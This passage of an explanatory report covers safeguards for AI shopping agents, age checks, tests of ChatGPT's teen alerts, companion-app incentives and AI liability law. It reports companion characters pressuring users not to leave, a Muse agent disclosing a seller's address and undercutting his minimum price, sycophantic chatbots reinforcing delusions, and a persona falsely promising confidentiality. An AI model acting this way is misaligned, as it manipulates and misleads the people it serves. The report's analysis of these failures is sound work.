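| Narrow access by default | More setup, more requests, fewer unprompted suggestions | Robb's pickup; much of the damage from prompt injection | Mistakes within the access granted |

Spending limits are easy to enforce because a payment has an exact amount, but choosing the right limit is harder. The average Muse purchase was more than $200 in October, so a $50 limit would interrupt much ordinary shopping, while a $300 limit would let many typical mistakes through. A limit on each purchase also does little without a daily limit, since ten $50 mistakes cost as much as one $500 mistake. Both limits have to cover every way the agent can pay. PPC Land's *meta puts an ai agent that buys things inside whatsapp us only* reports that an independent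 inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths.

A seller needs a minimum price, the opposite of a spending limit. Robb had set one for his other item, and Muse seems to have gone below it in conversation. Software outside the model can block a $250 payment more easily than it can recognise that the agent has given up $100 by saying "he'd probably take a bit less". Meta could let the agent negotiate freely but accept a deal only through a form that states the price, which the software could check against the seller's minimum. Buyers would sometimes be offered a price in the chat that the software then rejected, which would be irritating but less harmful than an unwanted sale.

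One-use card numbers and purchase protection deal with theft and with sellers who don't deliver. Muse already has both through the payment service Link, with little downside for the user. Neither protects against an agent that buys the wrong thing from an honest shop. In that case, the user needs a right to return the goods, so an agent could prefer shops with free returns, even at a slightly higher price.

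Delays suit messages better than purchases. Suppose Muse had held any message containing a home address for 15 minutes and alerted Robb. He could have stopped it without approving every reply, and the sale would have gone ahead if he did nothing. This keeps the agent useful to a busy user, but it treats a lack of response as approval. It would be safer to cancel a message containing an address if the user doesn't respond. Muse could answer a question about the keyboard's colour without any delay.

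Narrow access would have prevented the most harm in these cases, but it also limits the agent's usefulness the most. An agent without the address can't disclose it, and one that can read email but not delete it can't empty an inbox. But an agent needs information to be helpful, and one connected to nothing is little more than a chatbot. *AI agents can save you money* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that getting the most from an agent means giving up more privacy to technology companies with a mixed record on user data.

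The drawback is smaller if access starts narrow and widens as the task requires. Muse could have answered Robb's enquiries and bargained with buyers without the address, then asked for it once a buyer had agreed on a price. This approach would suit sales, bookings and most shopping, where the agent needs sensitive details only at the end. It would work badly for an agent meant to notice things unasked, such as a bill that has gone up, because the agent has to read the inbox to find them. But that agent could still read the inbox without permission to send, pay or share, and request those permissions only when it has found something.

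## Can services tell children from adults?

An approval request protects very little if a 13-year-old answers it. Meta restricted Muse to adults, OpenAI did the same with dots, and many chatbot laws give extra protection only to minors. These measures all depend on age assurance. To check age, a company can ask the user, get a signal from the phone, infer age from behaviour, estimate it from a face, or inspect an identity document. The more accurate methods generally need more sensitive data.

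### Five ways to check an age

With self-declaration, the user types a birth date and the service accepts it. This requires little data, but it fails whenever a child lies about their age. In 2022, Ofcom found that about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that listed them as an adult. ChatGPT also relied on a typed birth date in August 2025. Researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers at the time and judged more than half of its 1,200 answers dangerous, PBS reported.

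App stores can tell an app which age band a user is in, such as 13 to 15, without revealing the birth date. The band is based on the age that a parent or the phone's owner set on an Apple or Google account. Neither company appears to have published how often the band is wrong. The method fails when a child borrows a parent's tablet or opens the service in a browser. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* also reports that in mid-2025 Apple's age checks worked only if parental controls were on. Ambrose's proposed child flag has a similar gap, because a phone without a flag may belong to an adult or to a child whose parents never set one.

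OpenAI estimates age from behaviour. It says its model considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the stated age. Users don't have to do anything extra, but the company has to analyse the habits of adults as well as children. The method is probably less accurate for new accounts, which have no history, and for people close to 18, since a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old student may use ChatGPT for similar work at similar hours. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

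Face estimation uses a neural network, trained on faces of known age, to estimate a person's age from a selfie or short video. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six of these programs in 2024. The best had an average error of 3.1 years on visa photographs, compared with 4.3 for the best program of 2014. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, the program would classify about 30% of 16-year-olds as adults. A service can require an estimated age of at least 25, which would let through only about 1% of 16-year-olds, but 85% of 21-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age another way. Some people also cheat, as in July 2025, when British users of the chat service Discord passed its face check by showing the camera a video-game character.

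An identity document gives an exact birth date. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie to prove that the document is theirs. The best face-matching programs make mistakes in well under 1% of laboratory comparisons, but those tests don't measure how often a teenager gets through with an older brother's licence. Of the five methods, this one needs the most sensitive data, and it excludes adults who have no current document.

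### Moving the threshold

An age classifier gives each account a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats the user as a minor. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. If its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, the service will miss 1 million minors and restrict 4.5 million adults.

Lowering the threshold catches more children but also restricts more adults. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, these error rates mean the averages are 2.93 standard deviations apart (1.28 + 1.65). That distance doesn't change when the threshold moves, so it determines the other rows of the table.

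| Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 million | 1.7 million | 17% |
| 90% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| 95% | 500,000 | 9 million | 49% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 24.7 million | 71% |

Raising the share of minors caught from 90% to 99% protects another 900,000 minors and restricts another 20 million adults. The trade-off is worse for a product with few young users. If only 2% of the 100 million users were minors, the classifier that catches 90% of minors would flag 1.8 million of them and 4.9 million adults.

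Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. OpenAI lets adults confirm their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. In the original example, if 80% of the 4.5 million restricted adults did so, 3.6 million would have to submit a selfie or a document, and 900,000 would remain restricted. Children can appeal too. If 10% of the 9 million children caught did so, and the check wrongly passed 30% of those appeals, another 270,000 children would get the adult product.

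### What the companies do with the result

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features within ChatGPT, including a limit on sensitive content that the teenager can't turn off. It automatically covers anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and anyone the system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

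Parental controls are separate, and both the teenager and the parent have to agree to them (Fortune, 2026). A parent can then set quiet hours and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations, but TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the parent can't read the chats. A teenager can easily undo some of the settings. For example, parents can choose hours when new chats open in a tutoring mode, but the teenager can leave it by deleting the prefix "@study".

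Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether age prediction would switch the account of a child who had registered as an adult. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the test accounts never switched in many days of use, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Test accounts may lack a real teenager's habits, so the result doesn't show how many children the system misses. But a direct statement of age is strong evidence, and OpenAI's system seems to have given it very little weight.

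Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a version with parental controls was ready. The suspension covered people who had given a teenager's birth date and people whom Meta's age prediction classified as teenagers. Both groups kept access to Meta AI. TechRepublic reports that in August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving chatbots. A reliable age check is even more important for Muse, which has a minimum age of 18, because a child who gets past it has an agent that can send messages and spend money.

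### Four companion services in Australia

The eSafety Commissioner has published the most detailed official account of age checks on companion chatbots. On 16 October 2025, the regulator required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they had protected children from July to September. All four had relied on app-store ratings, the age users typed in, or both, and eSafety concluded that none had robust age assurance.

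| Service | Response to an underage user | Referral to help when a user mentioned self-harm | Safety staff | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Permanent ban or suspension | Yes | 37 | Age checks introduced and open-ended chat for minors ended in early 2026 |
| Chai | None | No | 6.5 | Free access ended by 8 March 2026 |
| Chub AI | Permanent ban or suspension | No | 0 | Service withdrawn |
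| Nomi | Permanent ban or suspension | No | 0 | Improved age assurance made or planned |

Character.AI had the best protections, including a stricter model for minors, fewer characters to choose from and a notice after an hour's use. But a child who claimed to be an adult would have received none of them.

The regulator's attention probably explains at least some of the later changes. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October, two weeks before the formal notice. Chai's decision to charge for access may deter children who can't pay, but it doesn't establish anyone's age.

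In a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 8% had used an AI companion, and 2% had used a companion app meant for adults. That 2% would be about 50,000 of the 2.5 million Australians that age. Many more had used general assistants. More than half of the children who had used either kind of product had asked it for personal advice, talked to it about their feelings or used it like a companion in some other way.

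### Two of four parents received no warning

For its November 2026 report *Safety Not Found*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm (known until 2026 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate) set up ChatGPT accounts for four fictional teenagers in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. Each account was linked to a parent's. Two of the parent accounts received no warning about a series of high-risk conversations.

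Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* gives the fullest account of the method. Each teenager's account listed an age of 13 and used the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts. From 13 to 16 October, they used each one to ask ChatGPT the same 30 questions, ten each on eating disorders, drug abuse, and suicide and self-harm, and started a new conversation for every question.

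The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often presenting it as homework or fiction, which raised the total to 98, or 82%. An answer counted as harmful if it contained dangerous information, even if it also included a warning or a crisis line. They were trying to get harmful answers, so neither figure is an estimate of what an ordinary teenager sees.

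The British and Irish parents each received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The Irish parent received a second one later, when OpenAI paused the teenager's account. The American and Canadian parents received nothing during the test or for at least five days after it ended. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, although half of the first answers on that subject were harmful and OpenAI had announced alerts for it in August.

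OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the researchers' method isn't applied consistently across AI products. The argument might be a fair objection to ranking ChatGPT below a competitor, but it doesn't explain why two parents heard nothing.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the group said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That can be true only if the group counted conversations rather than families, because parents in two of the four families received an alert. Four families are also too few to estimate a rate, since the 95% confidence interval for two out of four runs from about 7% to 93%. Each question was asked in a new conversation, so OpenAI's reviewers had less context than they would normally have for a real teenager in trouble.

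The institute's larger test, published in October, produced two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which may be a pattern.

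OpenAI replied that most of that testing may have finished before the parental controls became active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* (송, 2026) reports that activation takes several hours. This delay could explain the lack of alerts on the institute's new accounts, but it can't easily explain the American and Canadian results, because those accounts had been linked for at least a day. If alerts do depend on a long history, parents won't be alerted when a teenager in crisis mentions suicide for the first time.

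### Which laws require a check

Australia has the broadest age-check requirement in force for AI services. American chatbot laws often avoid the question by applying only to users the company knows are minors, which gives the company a reason not to find out users' ages. Other American laws make app stores or operating system providers responsible for determining age instead.

| Place | Law or bill | Required check |
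|---|---|---|
| Australia | Age-restricted material codes, mostly in force since 9 March 2026 | AI services at high risk of producing restricted material; app stores, for apps rated 18+ |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act; checks required since July 2025 | Services that provide pornography, including AI tools that generate it |
| Texas, Utah and Louisiana | App-store laws passed in 2025 | App stores, for each account holder; a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December |
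| California | Digital Age Assurance Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Operating systems ask for an age at set-up and pass on an age band, without requiring proof |
| California | Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026 | None; duties to minors apply when the company knows a user's age |
| US Congress | GUARD Act, a Senate bill | Companion chatbots would have to check every user |

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The ruling should help states defend similar checks for sexual chatbots. It is a weaker precedent for requiring age checks on general assistants, because most of their output is lawful for children to read.

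### Privacy, exclusion and evasion

Privacy is the most serious objection to checking everyone's age. In October 2025 Discord said that an attack on a supplier might have exposed identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping less data. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that its verification supplier, Persona, deletes a selfie or document within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. It would be better for a trusted organisation to check a document once and give the user's phone a proof that reveals only that the user is over 18.

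Predicting age from behaviour avoids the need for documents, but it gives the company another use for people's private habits. Users who object can verify their age with Persona where that option is available, and OpenAI will then stop predicting it. The data may also outlast the company that collected it. Brinsa reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for Character.AI's app, accounts and chat records, provided a court allows the chats to be transferred without asking users again.

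Mistaking an adult for a child does more harm when a service excludes children than when it filters what they see. An adult whom OpenAI places in ChatGPT for Teens can still use a chatbot, while an adult whom Character.AI takes for a child loses open-ended conversation. Companies should therefore require stronger evidence that a user is a child before refusing access than before turning on a filter. They can also offer several ways to appeal, so that someone without a passport can use a face check and someone whose face looks young can use a bank or phone account.

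Children can evade most checks with a borrowed phone or document, or with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Chub AI told Australians who searched for certain companions, "Please use a VPN", after explaining that the law restricted some content. Supporters of age checks reply that a check can be worthwhile if it keeps out most younger children, even if some determined 17-year-olds get past it. This is reasonable, but it means a regulator should judge a law by how many children still use the service several months later, not by how many fail the check on the first day.

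### The accuracy data that would decide the dispute

NIST can compare programs that estimate age from faces because companies submit them for testing on the same photographs. Nobody can test OpenAI's age prediction that way, because it relies on the company's own records. An independent auditor would have to recruit people of known age who already use ChatGPT and compare their ages with OpenAI's predictions.

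The sample does not need to be large. To estimate a catch rate of about 90% to within two percentage points, the auditor would need roughly 860 minors, or 4,300 to report each age from 13 to 17 separately. About 1,800 adults would be enough to estimate a false-flag rate of 5% to within one point. The auditor should report adults aged 18 to 24 separately and compare new accounts with old ones, since an average could hide poor results for young adults and new accounts. It should also measure how many appeals succeed and how many of those come from children.

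Children who lie about their age are unlikely to volunteer in front of their parents. Recruiting through schools and promising not to tell parents about individual accounts would reach more of them.

If OpenAI's system identified 95% of 13-year-olds within a week and wrongly flagged 2% of adults as children, a law requiring every adult to show a passport would be hard to justify. If it identified only 60%, legislators would have a much better argument for requiring face checks or documents, at least for sexual chatbots and for agents that can spend money. They would also need to know how much correct identification helps a child. Better age prediction would not fix the failures in ChatGPT's teen mode, which missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers thought necessary.

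## Do revenue and legal liability reward safer products?

A strict age check costs money to run and turns away some paying customers. A company may adopt one anyway if customers prefer a safer product, or if it expects to pay damages without one. So far, customers have mostly rewarded safeguards they can notice. Lawsuits have pushed large companies to change their products, sometimes within weeks, but they are a much weaker threat to a company with no money.

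### What each source of revenue encourages

| Source of revenue | What earns the company more | Risk to the user | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Customers who stay | A character that is hard to leave | Companion apps do this, but nobody has traced it to subscriptions |
| Advertising | Longer use; more data on each user | Conversations that drag on; wider data collection | Mostly inferred from social media |
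| Commissions | More and larger purchases | Needless suggestions; a preference for shops that pay | Inferred, because Meta has only announced its fees |
| Paid intimacy | Stronger attachment | Offers to upgrade at emotional moments | Alleged in a complaint about Replika |

A flat subscription gives a company little reason to lengthen conversations, because each reply uses computing power that the company has to pay for. Its most profitable customers keep paying but seldom use the product. Retention still matters, and the leaked Meta documents on chatbots that initiate conversations list it as a goal.

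Commissions could easily earn Meta more than subscriptions. Meta hasn't said how much it will charge businesses, but a 3% fee on a $200 purchase would be $6. Four such purchases a month would bring in $24 per user, compared with $20 from the cheaper Muse subscription. Meta would then lose the commission whenever a user saw an approval request and decided not to buy.

Advocacy groups alleged in a January 2025 complaint to the FTC that the Replika app offered paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. The FTC has not ruled on the complaint.

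Companies that are short of money have more reason to try all of these. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

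### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

The best evidence of commercial pressure on design comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps, exchange four messages with a character and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure.

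| App | Goodbyes that met emotional pressure | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other characters said they would suffer if the user left, or described physically holding the user back.

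Flourish, a wellness app, sold no premium features at the time, and its company is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. Its clean result fits the theory that revenue drives the behaviour, but it is only one app. Chai fits the theory badly because it carried advertising and still had the lowest rate of the other five apps. The audit also can't show that any company intended the behaviour, since a model trained on romantic fiction may plead with a departing user without anyone designing it to.

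The researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. All five tactics tested kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did, but this one worked best.

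Enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the same hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on a long relationship. However, the researchers paid participants and told them to say goodbye, and staying an extra 82 seconds is far from dependence. Nobody has tested the effect of a companion doing this every night for a year.

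### Advertising and safeguards in ChatGPT

Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for free users and those on the cheapest paid plan. It said that the advertisements would appear below ChatGPT's answers, with a label, and would not influence those answers. It also said that advertisers would not see users' conversations, and that it would not show advertisements to people it believed were under 18 or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

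This separation should stop a shoe company from buying a recommendation. It doesn't remove the incentive to keep people talking, because a longer conversation has more answers to put advertisements under. OpenAI said it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but outsiders can't check this. OpenAI could provide good evidence by randomly withholding advertisements from some free users and, after each major update, publishing how long each group talks.

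Free and paying users get many of the same safeguards. OpenAI's protections for teenagers don't depend on the plan, and in September 2025 the company said it would send some conversations with distressed users to a more careful model, whichever one the user had selected. But the models can differ by plan. When GPT-5 came out, free users who reached their limit moved to a smaller version. Paying customers have been able to keep older models for longer, including GPT-4o, so they sometimes used a model with older safety training. No company appears to have published failure rates by plan.

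The clearest difference is in privacy, where businesses get better terms. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data, but individuals have to opt out, even if they pay.

### When safety is good for business

Developers can reasonably argue that an unsafe product loses customers. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of its release, after users mocked it. Business customers can be even more demanding, because a leaked client file may cost them far more than a subscription. Anthropic got about 80% of its revenue from businesses in 2025, which gives it a strong reason to keep Claude reliable at work.

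This pressure works best on faults that buyers notice and care about. An employer will ask whether an agent can send a contract to the wrong person, but probably won't ask whether the agent makes employees feel guilty for logging off. Companion apps have few business customers to apply this pressure.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether emotional pressure would hurt a company's reputation. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional app. People's intention to stop using the app averaged 74 out of 100 when the character grabbed the user's arm, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. It averaged 43 when the character said it had one more thing to say, which was not statistically different from the neutral goodbye. This tactic, which kept people longest, did no measurable damage to the company. People were reacting to a single screenshot, and users might tire of the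 tactic if they saw it every evening, but the results suggest that a company has more reason to make its pressure subtle than to stop.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

In the United States, the FTC and the states can act against deceptive advertising. Under a policy that the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
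2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.
3. It is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt. The company also needs reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it. Vague praise, such as "the best assistant ever", is usually allowed because nobody takes it literally.

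Meta's description of Muse as "safe, secure, private" is a good test of deception law. "Private" may well mislead, because Meta could use people's queries by default and was technically able to look inside their machines. A reasonable buyer might think the word ruled out both. The FTC has long held that fine print doesn't cure a misleading headline, so it might not be enough for Meta to answer that it explained its use of data elsewhere. The privacy claim is probably material, since people are deciding whether to give Muse access to their email. "Safe" is harder to challenge because Meta never said how often Muse fails, and a court might treat the word as sales talk. No regulator has accused Meta of deception over this description.

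For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, not a large fine. Meta is in a weaker position because it is already under an FTC order that forbids it from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier order. Most deception cases are far smaller. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they made false claims about an AI marketing service.

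A persona can also make a false claim that the company's advertising staff never approved. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company later put users' chats up for sale. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, but American courts have barely considered whether a persona's promise binds the company that made it.

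Companies may also face conflicting demands. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC warned in a proposed policy that companies might deceive consumers if they steer a model's outputs to comply with certain state AI laws.

### When a design is defective

Product liability compensates people injured by a product. A design is usually defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a practical alternative would have avoided the danger at reasonable cost. States differ on which test they use. Meta's use of the word "safe" also matters, because advertising influences what consumers expect. The table applies the law to Matt Robb, whose address Muse gave to a buyer.

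| What the user has to show | Robb's case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller supplied a product | Muse is software that runs partly as an online service | Probably, but the law is unsettled |
| The design was defective | One permission covered his address; Muse could have asked again before sending it | Arguable |
| The defect caused the harm | Muse sent the address under that permission | Yes |
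| The law compensates that kind of harm | He had an unwanted visit and a bad rating | No |

Robb would almost certainly lose on the last point, because there was no injury to compensate. If the visitor had attacked somebody, there would be one, and the dispute would be about whether Meta should have foreseen it. Product liability therefore does little about the common failures of agents, such as wrong purchases and disclosures that have no further consequences. A user who wanted a refund for the wrong shoes would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

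Liability law has more to offer the families of people who died after using a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge in the Sewell Setzer case treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the design was defective.

### Allegations, settlements and one fine

One of the FTC's two separate investigations is a study of AI chatbots' impact on children, in which the agency accuses nobody of breaking the law. Seven companies received orders on 11 September 2025, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's parent (Lennett, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, 2025). The FTC asked how the firms make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters (Loeb & Loeb, *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*,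 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that such studies often take years to produce a public report.

The other investigation, by the FTC, could lead to enforcement. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October 2026 the agency demanded information from both companies about possible consumer-protection violations.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. They were Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The states want changes to ChatGPT as well as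 penalties and damages (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and in September it asked a court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

Texas followed on 23 October with a suit against OpenAI and Altman personally. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the allegation that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions", which treats the way the model talks as a deceptive claim. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, was funding the Texas attorney general's campaign for the Senate. That is a reason to read the petition sceptically, but it doesn't make the allegations false. None of these state suits had produced a finding against OpenAI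 by early December.

Texas wants $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). The total penalty will depend on how a court counts violations. For example, a misleading advertisement that 100,000 Texans relied on would cost OpenAI $10,000 if the court counted it as one violation, but $1 billion if it counted one violation per person.

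In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle a group of lawsuits by families. They did not disclose the terms. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five wrongful-death cases, but that label is probably too narrow, because CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes suits over self-harm as well as suicide. A settlement does not establish that the product caused the self-harm or suicides.

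Italy's data-protection authority, by contrast, has made a formal finding against Luka, Replika's maker. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for breaking European privacy law, partly because its age checks were inadequate. The decision concerned children's access and the handling of data, and did not find that Replika had made anyone dependent.

### What happens when the company runs out of money

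Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", although its computing costs alone exceeded its revenue. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer would get the app without most of the old liabilities, and anyone with an unpaid claim would have to seek a share of the proceeds along with other creditors. If ordinary creditors were owed $60 million and $30 million remained for them, a family with a $1 million claim would receive $500,000. The families could still seek payment from Google, which is solvent, but most small chatbot companies have no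 such partner.

Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the terms of the sale. The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it, and its financial backer was confidential. It won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from $10 million, while Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the new owner will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. The attorneys general had asked to exclude children's conversations, so their opposition probably helped. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

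Future users have less reason for confidence. If the new owner keeps little money in the company that runs the app, someone the app injures next year could face the same problem.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union is about to make some of these claims easier to bring. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI systems. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

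Someone harmed by a chatbot will find the causal link hardest to prove, because the company holds the logs. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The company stays responsible for faults that its own updates introduce, and it can't exclude liability in its terms of service.

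The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data files, but not money lost on a bad purchase or a breach of privacy alone. It would therefore not help Robb, though it would improve the chance of compensation for a user with a diagnosed illness.

OpenAI extended dots to the European Union on 2 December, a week before the cut-off for the new directive. The version released that day probably falls under the old directive, from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But the new directive treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market, even if the change is a software update. OpenAI replaces its models often, so dots could come under the new rules within months if an update creates a risk that the company's original assessment didn't foresee.

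### How quickly legal pressure changes a product

| Product | Legal step | Later change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italian regulator's emergency order, February 2023 | Service blocked in Italy | Same month |
| ChatGPT | Lawsuit by Adam Raine's family, August 2025 | Parental controls | About a month |
| Character.AI | Lawsuit by Sewell Setzer's mother, October 2024 | End of open-ended chat for minors | 13 months |
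| Facebook and Instagram | States' lawsuits, October 2023 | Design changes in a settlement | 34 months |

A lawsuit can lead a company to change its product long before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls within about five weeks of the Raine suit, and Character.AI gave teenagers a separate model within two months of the Setzer suit. Other pressures may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the suits at least sped up the changes. Quick changes are not necessarily effective. In a test of OpenAI's controls a year later, two of the four parent accounts received no warning. Both suits also came after a child had died.

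Large companies can afford to pay settlements, but the sums are now big enough to matter to them. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the potential cost of Meta's August 2026 settlements at about $18 billion, roughly 9% of its 2025 revenue. The settlements also address the fear that a safer product will lose users to its rivals. Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and pay similar amounts (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). Settlements this large over Facebook and Instagram give Meta good reason to be careful with Muse.

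The threat of damages is much weaker for small companion apps. By mid-2025, the 303 or so apps outside the top tenth had earned an average of about $80,000 each since launch, according to Appfigures. One serious injury claim could exceed everything such a company has earned, so doubling the damages would hardly change its behaviour. Compulsory insurance might change it, because an insurer would charge more for a dangerous design before anyone was hurt. An order like Italy's might also change it, since that order took effect at once and didn't depend on whether Luka could pay.
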